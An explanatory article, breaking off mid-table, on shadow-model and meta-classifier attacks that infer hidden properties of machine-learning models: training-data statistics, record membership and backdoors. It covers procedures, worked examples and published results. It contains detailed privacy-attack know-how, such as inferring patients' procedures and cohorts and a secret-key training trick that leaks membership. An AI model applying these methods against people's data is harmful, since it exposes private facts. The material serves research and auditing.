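# Shadow models and meta-classifiers: inferring hidden properties of a machine-learning model

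## What the attack infers and how it is put together

A shadow-model attack infers something that the owner of a machine-learning model has not disclosed, most often about the data used to train it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, until the model fits a set of examples, so the finished parameters depend on those examples. An attacker can rarely learn about the data by inspecting the parameters directly. For example, nobody can tell what share of the patients were women by looking at a few thousand parameters in a medical model. The attacker instead trains many similar models on data of known composition, trains a classifier to predict the composition from the model, and applies that classifier to the target model.

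The model under attack is the *victim model*, which many papers call the target model. The attacker trains *shadow models* to resemble it. The *meta-classifier* is a second classifier that takes as input a description of a whole model or of a model's outputs, whereas an ordinary classifier takes an input such as an image or a patient record. *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (Ateniese, Felici and colleagues, 2013) introduced the meta-classifier to infer hidden properties of a model. "Attack" is the usual term, though the person running one may be an auditor or a buyer who is entitled to ask about the model.

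### The hidden facts

Researchers have used the method mainly to infer a statistic of the training data, whether a single record was in that data, or whether the model has a backdoor.

*Property inference*, also called distribution inference, is the attempt to infer a statistic of the training data as a whole, such as the share of women. Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, give the example of a spam filter trained on a company's e-mail. Near the end of a financial quarter, an outsider who could infer from the filter that most of the messages were negative in tone might guess that the company's results were poor. Hartmann, Meynent and colleagues (2022), in *Distribution inference risks*, define the task broadly enough to cover choosing between two candidate values, choosing from a longer list, or estimating a number anywhere on a scale. In most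 earlier work, the attacker chose between two values.

*Membership inference* tries to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data. The attacker already has the record, but the fact that it was used for training can itself be sensitive. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* that learning that a patient's record was used to train a model associated with a disease can reveal that the patient has the disease.

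A *backdoored* model, also called trojaned, behaves normally except when its input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, describe a traffic-sign classifier that labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign when a particular sticker is on it. Here a defender uses the meta-classifier to classify a model as "backdoored" or "clean".

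Papers name these attacks inconsistently. In *Inference Attacks*, a survey of more than 200 works, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) found that some papers merge property inference with attribute inference (guessing a missing field in one person's record) and that others put membership inference under a different heading.

Researchers also disagree about how much property inference matters. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) rates the privacy risk as low, because a general property of a dataset is not a fact about any particular person in it. The paper makes an exception for federated learning, where several parties train a model together without pooling their data, if one party's data concern only one or a few people. This reasoning does not address commercial secrecy, which Ateniese and colleagues had in mind. Their attacker was a competitor who wanted to know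 what made a rival's training set better.

### The procedure

The steps are much the same whichever fact the attacker is after. In the version for a yes-or-no property:

1. Choose the property. The attacker has to bring the hypothesis, since the method tests candidate answers and does not discover new ones.
2. Build datasets D_1, ..., D_m from data resembling the victim's, some with the property and some without it. Suri and Evans keep the datasets the same size, because the meta-classifier may otherwise pick up a difference other than the intended one.
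3. Train a shadow model f_i on each D_i, as nearly as possible in the way the owner trained the victim. Label it b_i = 1 if D_i has the property and b_i = 0 if not.
4. Turn each shadow model into a list of numbers, its feature vector F(f_i).
5. Fit the meta-classifier to the labelled pairs (F(f_1), b_1), ..., (F(f_m), b_m).
6. Compute F(f_victim) in the same way and read off the meta-classifier's prediction.

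Most of the design work goes into F. An attacker who has the model's parameters can list them in a single vector. Without them, the attacker sends every model the same fixed inputs x_1, ..., x_k, the *query set*, and joins the outputs end to end, so that F(f) = [f(x_1), ..., f(x_k)]. If the model returns a probability for each of c classes, this vector has c × k entries. A language model has no short list of classes, so *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) describes using word frequencies instead. Each feature is the share of the model's generated answers that contain a chosen keyword. The label is then a ratio between 0 and 1, so the attacker fits a regression instead of a classifier.

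In membership inference, each labelled example is one model's output on one record, marked "in" or "out", so a single shadow model supplies as many training pairs as there are records to try on it. In property inference, a whole shadow model yields only one pair. The numbers of models used reflect this difference. Shokri and colleagues used between 10 and 100 shadow models depending on the dataset, while Suri and Evans trained 800 for each candidate distribution to fit their meta-classifier. Training the shadow models takes up a large part of the computation. Bai, Ye and colleagues (2025) report in *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* that 128 shadow copies of a large image classifier took about 154 hours.

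### What the attacker can see

*White-box* access means seeing the victim model's parameters. *Black-box* access means only sending inputs and reading outputs. Some black-box services return a confidence for every class, while others return only the predicted label.

Neither term specifies what the attacker knows about how the owner built the victim. According to Bai and colleagues, shadow-model attacks usually assume that the attacker knows the training algorithm, including the architecture, and has data from the same distribution as the victim's training data. A black-box attacker in this literature is therefore often well informed. Shokri and colleagues considered an attacker who does not know the architecture but can train shadow models through the same commercial service that produced the victim.

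*Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models* (Pareja Monturiol, Sinnot and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on LORIS, a model on a US government website that predicts whether a cancer patient will respond to immunotherapy. The researchers tried to infer which of six public patient cohorts, ranging from 35 to 964 people, had gone into the training set. This task is membership inference for groups. They trained 100 shadow models for every combination of cohorts and every training configuration. To allow a comparison of access levels, F was built from either the models' outputs on the same 100 patients or their parameters. LORIS uses logistic regression, a simple weighted-sum model, and the researchers also attacked small neural networks trained for the same purpose. The scores below are the share of cohort labels that the meta-classifier got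 right, and guessing would score 0.5.

| Victim model | Labels only | Confidences | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, one training run | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Logistic regression, averaged over repeated runs | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Small neural network | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.63 |

In every row, the attack did better with confidences than with labels. Parameters improved it further for logistic regression, which has only 22 of them, each with a fixed meaning. For the neural network, which has 818 parameters, the white-box attack did worse than the attack that saw only labels. A white-box attacker can also run the model and collect its outputs, so in principle they can never be worse off. The low score therefore reflects how hard the parameters are to learn from. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues offer the same explanation.

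An attacker who sees only a model's outputs can sometimes recover its parameters. For logistic regression, precise enough outputs determine the parameters, and the team reconstructed LORIS's approximately from the rounded figures on its website. The meta-classifier assigned the true training cohort a probability of 1.00, and every other cohort less than 0.001, when given the officially released parameters. With the reconstructed parameters, it assigned 0.99 to the true cohort but also 0.81 to a cohort the developers had held out for testing. The error probably arose because the two cohorts are the training and test parts of one original dataset. The conditions favoured the attack, since the candidate cohorts were public and the architecture and training procedure were known.

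### Why it should work on a model the attacker did not train

The meta-classifier learns only from shadow models. Applying it to the victim assumes, as Shokri and colleagues state outright, that models trained in similar ways on similar data behave alike. If that holds, a pattern that separates shadow models with the property from those without it will also separate victim models.

As an example with invented numbers, let F(f) be model f's mean confidence on a fixed query set. Five shadow models trained on data without the property score 0.60, 0.62, 0.61, 0.64 and 0.63, and five trained on data with it score 0.69, 0.71, 0.70, 0.72 and 0.73. The group averages are 0.62 and 0.71, and the simplest meta-classifier is a threshold at their midpoint, 0.665. If the victim model scores 0.70, which is above the threshold, the attacker concludes that its training data had the property.

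Now suppose, still with invented numbers, that the victim's architecture differs from that of the shadow models and raises every score by 0.08. A victim without the property, which would have scored 0.62, scores 0.70. As before, the attacker concludes that the victim has the property, but this time the conclusion is wrong. The attacker cannot detect the error from their own data, because 0.70 is in the middle of the range for shadow models with the property, and the threshold would correctly sort any number of further shadow models. Only a test on models with the victim's architecture would reveal the error.

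The Threshold Test of Suri and Evans uses shadow models to set a cut-off for accuracy on a chosen data sample, then classifies the victim by which side of the cut-off its accuracy falls on. *Shadow-victim mismatch*, meaning any difference in data, architecture or training between the shadow and victim models, can make attacks less accurate. *Dissecting Distribution Inference* (Suri, Lu and colleagues, 2022) tested a stronger attack on US census data, using several types of shadow and victim models. The attack picked the right training distribution 86.9% of the time on average when shadow and victim models had similar learning capacity, and 72.7% when they did not.

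Bai and colleagues studied the same dependence in membership inference. They deleted a small random share of the shadow models' weights, then measured how much the shadow models' outputs on training data overlapped with the victim's. The attack was weaker when the overlap was lower. However, shadow models need not match the victim in quality, since Xu and colleagues detected backdoors with shadow models that were clearly less accurate than the victims.

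### Measuring success

*Accuracy* is the share of an attack's answers that are correct. Experimenters usually test on equal numbers of cases with and without the property, so that guessing scores 50%. When an attack must distinguish between two candidate training distributions for a model, its accuracy is usually called *distinguishing accuracy*. For a property on a continuous scale, the natural measure is the average error, compared with that of the best blind guess. Hartmann and colleagues note that if every ratio from 0 to 1 is equally likely, always answering one half gives an average error of a quarter.

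Accuracy depends on where the attacker puts the threshold, but the *AUC* does not. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If ten victims had the invented scores above, each raised by 0.08, all of them would score over the 0.665 threshold and accuracy would be 50%. The AUC would still be 1, because every victim with the property would score higher than every victim without it. An attacker with only one victim and a threshold taken from the shadow models could not make use of that ranking.

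Both measures are averages, which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* are the wrong way to judge a threat to privacy. They compare an attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about the rest with one that has a 50.05% chance of being right about any person. The two are equally accurate, but the second is practically useless, while the first is dangerous to the people it identifies.

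They recommend reporting the *true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate*, which is the share of real members an attack finds when it wrongly labels very few non-members, often 1% or fewer, as members. They demonstrate this with a simple attack that calls a record a member if the model's error on it is small. Against an image classifier, the attack was 60% accurate, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it found no members. Of the 1% of records with the smallest error, which the attack rated most likely to be members, 48% were members. Its accuracy came from records with large errors, which it reliably identified as non-members.

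The choice of measure also affects how much an attack appears to lose by training on shadow models instead of the victim. *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares a meta-classifier trained on shadow models with one trained on the victim's true membership labels, which a real attacker would not have. Averaged over six text collections, the AUC was only slightly lower with shadow models, at 0.858 against 0.878. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the shadow-trained version found 19.5% of members against 27.4%, a relative drop of more than a quarter.

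## Reading training-data properties from model parameters, 2013 to 2018

### A competitor with a copy of the model

The competitor whom Ateniese and colleagues had in mind has bought a copy of a rival's software, such as a speech recogniser.

This attacker gets the classifier only after training, so they cannot tamper with the training process. They have white-box access, since a skilled buyer can extract the parameters by analysing the program as it runs. They also know which learning algorithm the vendor used, since vendors often advertise it. The team had no legal permission to attack a commercial product, so they attacked models built with open-source tools that implement the same algorithms.

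Ateniese and colleagues always wanted to infer a property that the training records did not state, such as speakers' accents. No field in a speech recogniser's training data gives the speaker's accent, but the accent changes the sounds that the recogniser learns to turn into words. To show how a model can absorb such facts, they borrowed a textbook network with eight inputs, three hidden neurons and eight outputs. The network learns to reproduce its input, which always consists of seven 0s and a single 1. After training, the outputs of the three hidden neurons, rounded to whole numbers, form a different binary code for each of the eight inputs, from 000 to 111. An observer could work out from this code that there were eight different training examples.

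### Many labelled rows from each shadow model

In the general procedure, each shadow model becomes one feature vector. Ateniese and colleagues instead split each shadow model C_i into parts and represented each part as a separate feature vector, giving a_1, ..., a_r. Every part gets the whole model's label, l_i, which records whether the model's dataset had the property. The rows (a_1, l_i), ..., (a_r, l_i) then go into the meta-classifier's training table.

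The models they attacked divide naturally into parts. One kind has a block of numbers for each speech sound, and the other has a list of stored examples. Splitting the shadow models into these parts produces far more labelled rows than there are shadow models, which helps because training shadow models is the step that takes the most computation. It also allows for models with different numbers of parts, which would not fit into a fixed-length vector.

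The drawback is that the meta-classifier makes a separate prediction for each part, while an attacker wants one answer about the victim model. The algorithm has no step for combining the predictions, though a majority vote would be an obvious choice. In both main experiments, the meta-classifier was a decision tree, which sorts each row by a series of comparisons, such as whether one number in it is above a certain value.

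### Was the training speech all Indian English?

The speech recogniser was a *hidden Markov model*, which treats a sequence of observations as produced by a chain of unseen states. Here the states are successive stages of a phoneme, one of the distinct sounds of a language. At each step the model either stays in its current state or moves to the next, so sounds can vary in length. Training sets the probabilities of staying and moving, and the mean and variance of the acoustic measurements each state produces.

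Ateniese and colleagues used only the means and variances. The training software initialises these from averages over all the recordings and then refines them, so the team expected them to retain traces of the speakers' voices. Each row described one phoneme in one model:

(phoneme, μ_1, ..., μ_25, σ_1, ..., σ_25, label)

Here the μ values are means, the σ values are variances, and the label is "Indian" or "not Indian".

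The team took 11,137 English recordings from VoxForge, a public speech collection that lists each speaker's accent. They grouped the recordings by accent, chose ones made with similar equipment and reduced the background noise. They trained some shadow models only on speakers of Indian English and the others only on speakers with other accents. The meta-classifier's training table had 5,420 rows, half of them from each group. The test table had 1,016 rows, 242 of them from the Indian English group.

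The meta-classifier correctly labelled 220 of the 242 Indian rows, so its *recall*, the share of Indian rows it found, was 0.91. It also labelled 72 of the 774 other rows as Indian, so its *precision*, the share of rows labelled Indian that really were, was only 0.75.

To improve on this, the team looked for the phonemes that differ most between accents. They used the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q:

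D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ_i P(i) log(P(i)/Q(i))

It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The team trained 100 speech models without Indian speakers and one with Indian speakers only, then computed the divergence between them for each phoneme. They kept the five phonemes with the largest divergence and trained a new meta-classifier on those rows alone. Precision on the Indian class rose to 0.95 and recall to 0.99, while the decision tree shrank from more than 811 nodes to 21. (The published table of counts agrees with these figures only if its two class labels are swapped.)

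Much of the gain in precision came from a change in the test data. Precision rises when the class being detected is more common, and Indian rows made up 24% of the first test but 44% of the second, which had only 314 rows. With its error rates unchanged, the original meta-classifier would have reached a precision of about 0.89 on the second test's mix of rows. The error rates are a fairer comparison. The share of non-Indian rows wrongly labelled Indian fell from 9.3% to 3.4%, and the share of Indian rows missed fell from 9.1% to 1.4%. Choosing the phonemes therefore helped, though less than the rise in precision from 0.75 to 0.95 suggests.

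### Did the training traffic go to Google?

A *support vector machine* separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Only the training examples nearest the boundary, called *support vectors*, determine its position, and the trained model stores them. An attacker who reads the model's parameters therefore sees some of its training records.

Ateniese and colleagues trained 70 support vector machines to distinguish web traffic from DNS traffic, the lookups that convert website names into network addresses. Each training record summarised a stream of packets from one machine to another, including its duration and the number of bytes sent. In the training data for 35 of the classifiers, all the web traffic went to Google's search engine, and for the other 35 none of it did. The team removed the source and destination addresses, so no record openly identified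 Google.

The 70 models contained 5,291 support vectors in total, and each vector became one row of data for the meta-classifier. The team tested the meta-classifier by *cross-validation*, dividing the rows into equal groups called folds and testing on each fold after training on the rest. They report a precision of 0.954 and a recall of 0.932 for Google traffic, although their table of counts implies about 0.96 for both.

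Because each row was a real traffic record, the meta-classifier could succeed largely by learning what Google traffic looks like. This is still a leak, because the model's owner may not have meant to disclose any records, but it depends on the model storing part of its training data, which most models do not do. The team also saw a clear difference between the two kinds of traffic in a clustering model, even when they trained it with differential privacy, which adds noise to hide individual records.

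### What the scores measure

The two speech tests and the traffic test scored rows. The table compares the attack's accuracy, calculated from the published counts, with the accuracy of always giving the more common answer.

| Test | Rows tested | Always the commoner answer | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, all phonemes | 1,016 | 76% | 91% |
| Speech, five phonemes | 314 | 56% | 97% |
| Traffic | 5,291 | 54% | 96% |

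The attack beat the simple rule each time. Its margin in the first speech test was 15 percentage points, much smaller than a reader might assume from the 91% result.

These figures measure how well the attack classified rows, not whole models. The traffic test had 70 models with about 76 rows each, and the meta-classifier mislabelled 193 rows. If those errors were spread evenly, a majority vote over each model's rows would have classified every model correctly, but if they were concentrated, the attack could have been wrong about two or three models and almost perfect on the rest. The speech test probably had fewer models. English has roughly 40 phonemes, so 1,016 rows would come from about 25 models.

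In the traffic experiment, the meta-classifier may also have been tested on rows from models it had seen in training. A real attacker has no labelled rows from the victim. Ateniese and colleagues do not say that they kept each model's rows in the same fold. If they assigned rows to ten folds at random, the meta-classifier would have trained on about 68 other rows from the same model as a typical test row, all correctly labelled. Anything distinctive about that model could then have helped the meta-classifier, even if unrelated to Google.

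The speech experiment had a separate test set, but its row counts raise the same doubt. If every model contributed one row per phoneme, the number of test rows in each class would be a multiple of the number of phonemes. The counts are 242 and 774, whose largest common factor is 2, so some models must have contributed incomplete sets of rows. Those models may have lacked some phonemes, or their rows may have been split between the training and test sets.

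Accent may not have been the only difference between the two groups of speech models. One of the most useful numbers in the decision tree was a variance, σ_2, which was shifted between the groups across the phonemes overall. Accent could cause such a shift, but so could remaining differences between microphones or individual speakers. Selecting similar equipment reduces this risk but does not remove it.

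Finally, the properties tested were extreme. The training speech was either all Indian or not Indian at all, and either all of the web traffic went to Google or none of it did. Ateniese and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers trained on such biased data would probably perform badly and that companies would be unlikely to sell them. They write that attacking a commercial product would only require preparing suitable shadow datasets, but they did not test this on subtler properties. Their experiments are good evidence that parameters can carry traces of the training data's properties, but they provide little evidence of how often an attacker would be right about a new model trained on an ordinary mixture.

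### Why a neural network's weights have no fixed order

The 2013 method performed poorly on neural networks. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to the networks' large number of parameters and partly to a symmetry in how they are built.

In a *fully connected* network, every neuron in a layer receives the outputs of all the neurons in the layer before. It multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results with a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the total. Consider a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output:

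f(x) = v_1·r(w_1x + b_1) + v_2·r(w_2x + b_2)

The function r replaces negative numbers with zero. In an invented example, neuron A has incoming weight w = 2, bias b = −1 and outgoing weight v = 3, and neuron B has w = −1, b = 4 and v = 5. For x = 1, neuron A contributes 3 × 1 = 3 and neuron B contributes 5 × 3 = 15, so the output is 18.

Swapping the neurons only changes the order in which the two contributions are added, so the output is the same for every x. The list of parameters (w_1, b_1, v_1, w_2, b_2, v_2), however, changes completely:

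- with A first: (2, −1, 3, −1, 4, 5)
- with B first: (−1, 4, 5, 2, −1, 3)

The n neurons in a layer can be ordered in n! = n × (n − 1) × ... × 1 ways without changing the function the network computes. For ten neurons, this is 3,628,800 orderings. The counts multiply across layers, so a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons has about 13 trillion equivalent parameter lists.

Training starts from random weights, so a neuron with a particular role can end up in a different position in each shadow model. An ordinary meta-classifier looks for patterns at fixed positions in its input. If a large incoming weight on such a neuron reveals the property, the meta-classifier has to learn this separately for every position the neuron might occupy. The attacker could add reordered copies of each shadow model to the meta-classifier's training data, but could cover only a tiny fraction of the possible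 orderings in a network of realistic size.

### Two ways to remove the order

To remedy this, Ganju, Wang and colleagues (2018) proposed two ways to describe a network so that equivalent orderings of its neurons get the same description, in *Property Inference Attacks on Fully Connected Neural Networks using Permutation Invariant Representations*.

One approach is to sort the neurons in each layer by a fixed rule before listing the parameters. In the example, putting the neuron with the largest incoming weight first turns both lists into (2, −1, 3, −1, 4, 5). The attacker can then use an ordinary meta-classifier. But sorting is fragile when two neurons have similar values. If their incoming weights are 2.0 and 1.9 in one shadow model and 1.9 and 2.0 in another, the neurons change places, and all their other parameters move with them.

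The other way is to treat each layer as a set, which has no order. As Suri and Evans describe the design, the meta-classifier applies a function φ_i to the parameters of every neuron in layer i, then adds up the results to get a description of the layer:

L_i = Σ_j φ_i(neuron j)

A sum does not depend on the order of its terms. In the two-neuron example, let φ(w, b, v) = (w × v, b + v). Neuron A gives (6, 2) and neuron B gives (−5, 9), and the total is (1, 11) in either order.

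In practice φ_i is a small neural network, which the attacker trains together with the part of the meta-classifier that makes the final prediction. Adding up the raw parameters would lose too much information. For instance, incoming weights of 2 and −1 have the same total as weights of 1 and 0. Training φ_i lets the meta-classifier learn a description in which the differences relevant to the property remain after the addition.

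In the example, φ received all three of a neuron's parameters. In deeper networks it usually receives the neuron's incoming weights, whose order depends on the order of the neurons in the previous layer. The design therefore also uses features from earlier layers when it processes a later one.

Treating layers as sets also makes the meta-classifier smaller, because all the neurons in a layer share one φ_i. A layer of 100 neurons with 50 inputs each has 5,100 parameters, counting biases. A meta-classifier for the raw list needs an input for each of them, whereas φ_i takes only one neuron's 51 parameters at a time. The smaller size helps when the attacker has only hundreds of training examples, each of which is a whole shadow model.

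Two networks that compute the same function can still have different sorted lists and sums. For example, the owner of the network containing neuron A can double A's incoming weight and bias and halve its outgoing weight, which gives (4, −2, 1.5). This changes both the list and the sum but not the function the network computes. Ganju and colleagues suggested that owners could rescale neurons in this way as a defence against the attack.

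### What the attack on neural networks inferred

Ganju compared several ways to describe a neural network in a master's thesis completed earlier the same year, *Inferring properties of neural networks with intelligent designs* (2018). They included a sorted list, a graph and a group of sets, and the sets worked best. Wu and colleagues report that accounting for the order of neurons raised the lowest accuracy by 30 percentage points and the highest by 27, compared with the baseline method.

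The team tested the attack on synthetic data and several real datasets. The survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) lists the real datasets as US census records, MNIST handwritten digits, CelebA celebrity photographs, and readings from hardware performance counters, which record activity inside a processor.

According to Suri and Evans, the attack distinguished networks trained on census data with 38% women from those trained on data with 65% women 97% of the time. It distinguished networks trained on data with no white people from those trained on data with 87% white people 100% of the time. For each comparison, the team trained 1,600 shadow models, 800 per distribution.

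These results are stronger evidence than those of 2013 because each test case was a whole model, and because the mixtures compared, 38% and 65% women, could plausibly occur in real data. However, the team let the shadow and victim models share training data, and the 97% figure fell sharply when Suri and Evans prevented this.

Ganju and colleagues also did two case studies on properties that had no obvious connection to the victim's task. A classifier that recognised smiling faces revealed information about how attractive the people in its training photographs were. Another classifier detected Bitcoin mining from performance counters, and the attack inferred whether its training logs came from machines patched against Meltdown and Spectre, two processor vulnerabilities made public in 2018. An intruder could use this information because unpatched machines may be open to attack.

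According to *Property Inference Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Parisot, Pejó and Spagnuelo, 2021), the team behind the smile classifier used an existing network to turn each photograph into a list of numbers, then trained a fully connected network on those lists. The attack read only the weights of the second network.

The set-based description became standard for attacks that read parameters. Tian (2023), in *Manipulating Transfer Learning for Property Inference*, found that all the earlier white-box attacks covered there used it. It requires the shadow models to have the victim's architecture, since each φ_i takes a fixed number of inputs. Andreis, Bedionita and colleagues (2024), in *Set-based Neural Network Encoding Without Weight Tying*, developed an encoder for predicting network properties in general that can handle different architectures and sizes together.

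### Extending the method to convolutional networks

Most image classifiers of the period used *convolutional* layers, which the 2018 method could not handle. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights across an image. Each grid responds to a learned local pattern, such as an edge, and produces one output channel, a map of where that pattern occurs.

Parisot and colleagues attacked such networks without correcting for the order of neurons. For each of nine architectures, they trained 1,800 shadow models to recognise whether a person's mouth was open, using 2,000 CelebA photographs per model. The meta-classifier, an ordinary neural network, used the raw weights to infer whether at least 70% of the photographs showed men. Its accuracy was clearly above the baseline for all nine architectures, so raw weights are still usable, although the order of neurons makes them harder to use. The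 test was favourable because the shadow and test models drew their photographs at random from the same collection. With 3.6 million draws from some 200,000 photographs, each photograph would have appeared in about 18 models.

Suri and Evans extended the set-based method to convolutional layers. The weights of such a layer form a four-dimensional block of size k_1 × k_2 × c_in × c_out, where k_1 and k_2 are the height and width of each grid of weights, and c_in and c_out are the numbers of input and output channels. The attacker cannot treat all these weights as an unordered set, because moving a weight from the top of a grid to the bottom changes the pattern the grid detects. But the output channels can be reordered like neurons if the next layer is reordered to match.

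Suri and Evans therefore flatten the block into a table with k_1 × k_2 × c_in rows and c_out columns. Each column holds all the weights for one output channel, in a fixed order. The meta-classifier applies φ_i to each column and adds up the results, as it would for neurons, so the order of the columns does not affect the sum. For example, a layer with 3 × 3 grids, 16 input channels and 32 output channels has 4,608 weights, which become 32 columns of 144 numbers.

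With this change they could attack networks of up to eight layers, trained from scratch on photographs. Earlier work had attacked only networks with two or three fully connected layers. They also tested which layers were most informative. When the property was the share of women, the attack worked much better with the convolutional layers than with the fully connected ones, and better still with both. For the share of old people, it worked best with the fully connected layers alone.

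## Inferring membership from model outputs, 2016 to 2018

All the attacks on parameters need a copy of the model, which a company doesn't provide if it offers the model only as an online service. In 2016, Shokri and colleagues adapted the method to such black-box models and changed its goal from property inference to membership inference.

*Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (Hu, Salcic and colleagues, 2021) traces membership inference to genomics, where Homer and colleagues showed that published statistics about a genetic dataset can reveal whether a particular person's genome is in it. Their test compared the published figures with those for the general population. A classifier comes with no such figures, so Shokri and colleagues used shadow models to learn how a model's outputs on training records differ from its outputs on other records.

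### Shadow training

The attacker has a record x, its correct class y, and the victim's output for x, which is a list of confidences, one per class. As in property inference, they train shadow models to resemble the victim, but for each one they also set aside a test set as large as its training set. They then:

1. Send each shadow model its own training records and label the outputs "in". Send it the test records and label those outputs "out".
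2. Group the labelled outputs by the true class of the record, and train one attack classifier for each class.
3. Give the victim's output for x to the attack classifier for class y.

Each class needs its own classifier because typical confidences differ between classes. A confidence of 0.6 might be ordinary for an unseen record in an easy class but a sign that a record in a hard class was in the training set.

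In the main experiment, the victim model classified shoppers into 100 purchasing styles. The team trained 20 shadow models on 10,000 records each, which gave 400,000 labelled outputs, or about 4,000 per class. The attack classifiers were neural networks with one hidden layer of 64 neurons. The shadow models' training sets could overlap with each other but not with the victim's.

### Why overfitting reveals members

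Training raises a model's confidence in the correct class of each training record. Part of this gain comes from patterns that hold across the whole population, which help equally with unseen records. An *overfitted* model has also learned details peculiar to individual training records. Those details do not recur in other records, so the model's predictions are more confident and accurate on its training records than on new ones.

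Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, made the connection exact. They measure an attack by its *advantage*, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Suppose an attacker calls a record a member whenever the victim classifies it correctly. The share of members this rule finds is the victim's accuracy on its training data, and the share of non-members it wrongly accuses is the victim's accuracy on new data. Therefore:

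advantage = training accuracy − test accuracy

If half the records are members, the rule is right with probability ½ + ½ × advantage. For a victim with 100% training accuracy and 66% test accuracy, the advantage is 0.34 and the rule is right 67% of the time. The rule needs only the predicted label, without shadow models or confidences.

A gap between training and test accuracy is sufficient for leakage but not necessary. Yeom and colleagues designed a malicious training algorithm that adds extra records, computed from the real ones with a secret key. Anyone with the key can then test membership by querying the model on the extra records. The change lowered the accuracy of three image classifiers by between 1.4 and 4.7 percentage points. Models trained honestly can also leak membership. In *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models*, Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues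 (2018) studied digit classifiers that were not overfitted. They found 16 images out of 20,000 whose membership they could infer with over 90% precision in 74% of the models. They used a separate statistical test for each record because the outputs for members and non-members differed too little for ordinary shadow training.

Simply correlating the accuracy gap with attack success also overstates the gap's effect. In *Membership Inference Attacks and Generalization* (2022), Baluta, Shen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 to 0.98 between the gap and the accuracy of the multiple-shadow-model attack. But larger networks had both larger gaps and more leakage. In one comparison, going from almost no gap to a gap of 91 points appeared to raise attack accuracy by 47 points, but the estimate fell to 30 points after the team adjusted for network size.

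### Where the shadow data comes from

An attacker who has no data like the victim model's training data can synthesise some by querying the model. Shokri and colleagues assumed that records the model classifies with high confidence would resemble its training data, and they used hill climbing to search for such records.

To make a record of class c, the algorithm starts from random values and queries the victim model for its confidence in c. It then changes k randomly chosen features and keeps the new version if the confidence is at least as high. After ten rejections in a row, it halves k. Once the model ranks c first with a confidence above 0.2, the algorithm accepts the record with a probability equal to that confidence, and otherwise keeps searching. For the purchase records, which had 600 yes-or-no features, one per product, k started at 128 and could fall to 4.

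An attack classifier trained on these records cannot simply learn that high confidence means "in", because the "out" records come from the same search and the victim model is confident about them too.

The search fails if random changes rarely lead to a confident prediction. Shokri and colleagues warn that it may not work for high-resolution images in a complex task, where the number of possible inputs is enormous. It also had trouble with rare classes. The attack's precision was below 0.1 for a few classes, each of which made up less than 0.6% of the victim's training data. The number of queries is another obstacle. The search averaged 156 queries per record, so the 30,000 synthetic records required about 4.7 million.

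The attacker may instead know some population statistics, such as the share of shoppers who buy each product. They can then create records by drawing each feature independently at its known frequency. This takes no queries, but the records don't reflect which products people tend to buy together.

The third source is real data that differs somewhat from the victim's. Shokri and colleagues simulated it by flipping 10% or 20% of the features in real records.

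### Tests on commercial services

Google and Amazon both offered services that trained a model on a customer's data and let the customer query it. Google disclosed nothing about the algorithm and offered no settings, while Amazon let customers change a few, such as the number of passes over the data. Shokri and colleagues created their own victim models on each service from 10,000 purchase records, rather than attacking models that somebody else had built and deployed. They then trained shadow models on the same service with other records. They did not need to know the algorithm, because the service used the same hidden procedure to train the victim and shadow models.

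They report a median accuracy of 94% for Google and 74% for Amazon's default settings, but these figures are precisions, calculated for each class. The attack found nearly all members on both services, so with equal numbers of members and non-members, a precision of 74% means that it also wrongly labelled about 35% of non-members as members.

The Google results cover several datasets. The table's last column gives the precision of the rule that calls every correctly classified record a member, calculated from the victim model's training and test accuracies.

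| Victim's task (number of classes) | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack precision | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income (2) | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.503 | 0.502 |
| Handwritten digits (10) | 0.984 | 0.928 | 0.517 | 0.515 |
| Purchases (2) | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.505 | 0.504 |
| Purchases (10) | 0.999 | 0.866 | 0.550 | 0.536 |
| Purchases (20) | 1.000 | 0.781 | 0.590 | 0.561 |
| Purchases (50) | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.860 | 0.591 |
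| Purchases (100) | 0.999 | 0.659 | 0.935 | 0.603 |
| Locations visited (30) | 1.000 | 0.673 | 0.678 | 0.598 |
| Hospital stays (100) | 0.668 | 0.517 | 0.657 | 0.564 |

In the first three rows, neither method did much better than guessing, and the shadow models added almost nothing. They added a lot with 50 or 100 purchase classes, so most of the information about membership in those cases must have been in the confidences. Shokri and colleagues suggest that a model with more classes has to retain more about its training data.

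The type of model also affects how much membership information leaks. On the 100-class purchase task, Amazon's default model was 94% accurate on its training data and 47% on new records, a larger gap than Google's model had, yet it leaked less.

The hospital victim model predicted a patient's main procedure from Texas discharge records. The attack used 10 shadow models and had an average precision of 0.657. Precision was above 0.7 for half of the procedures and above 0.85 for more than 20, so patients who had certain procedures were much more exposed than others.

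The shadow data made a large difference. For the 100-class purchase model on Google's service, the results were as follows, with accuracy calculated for equal numbers of members and non-members:

| Shadow data | Shadow models | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
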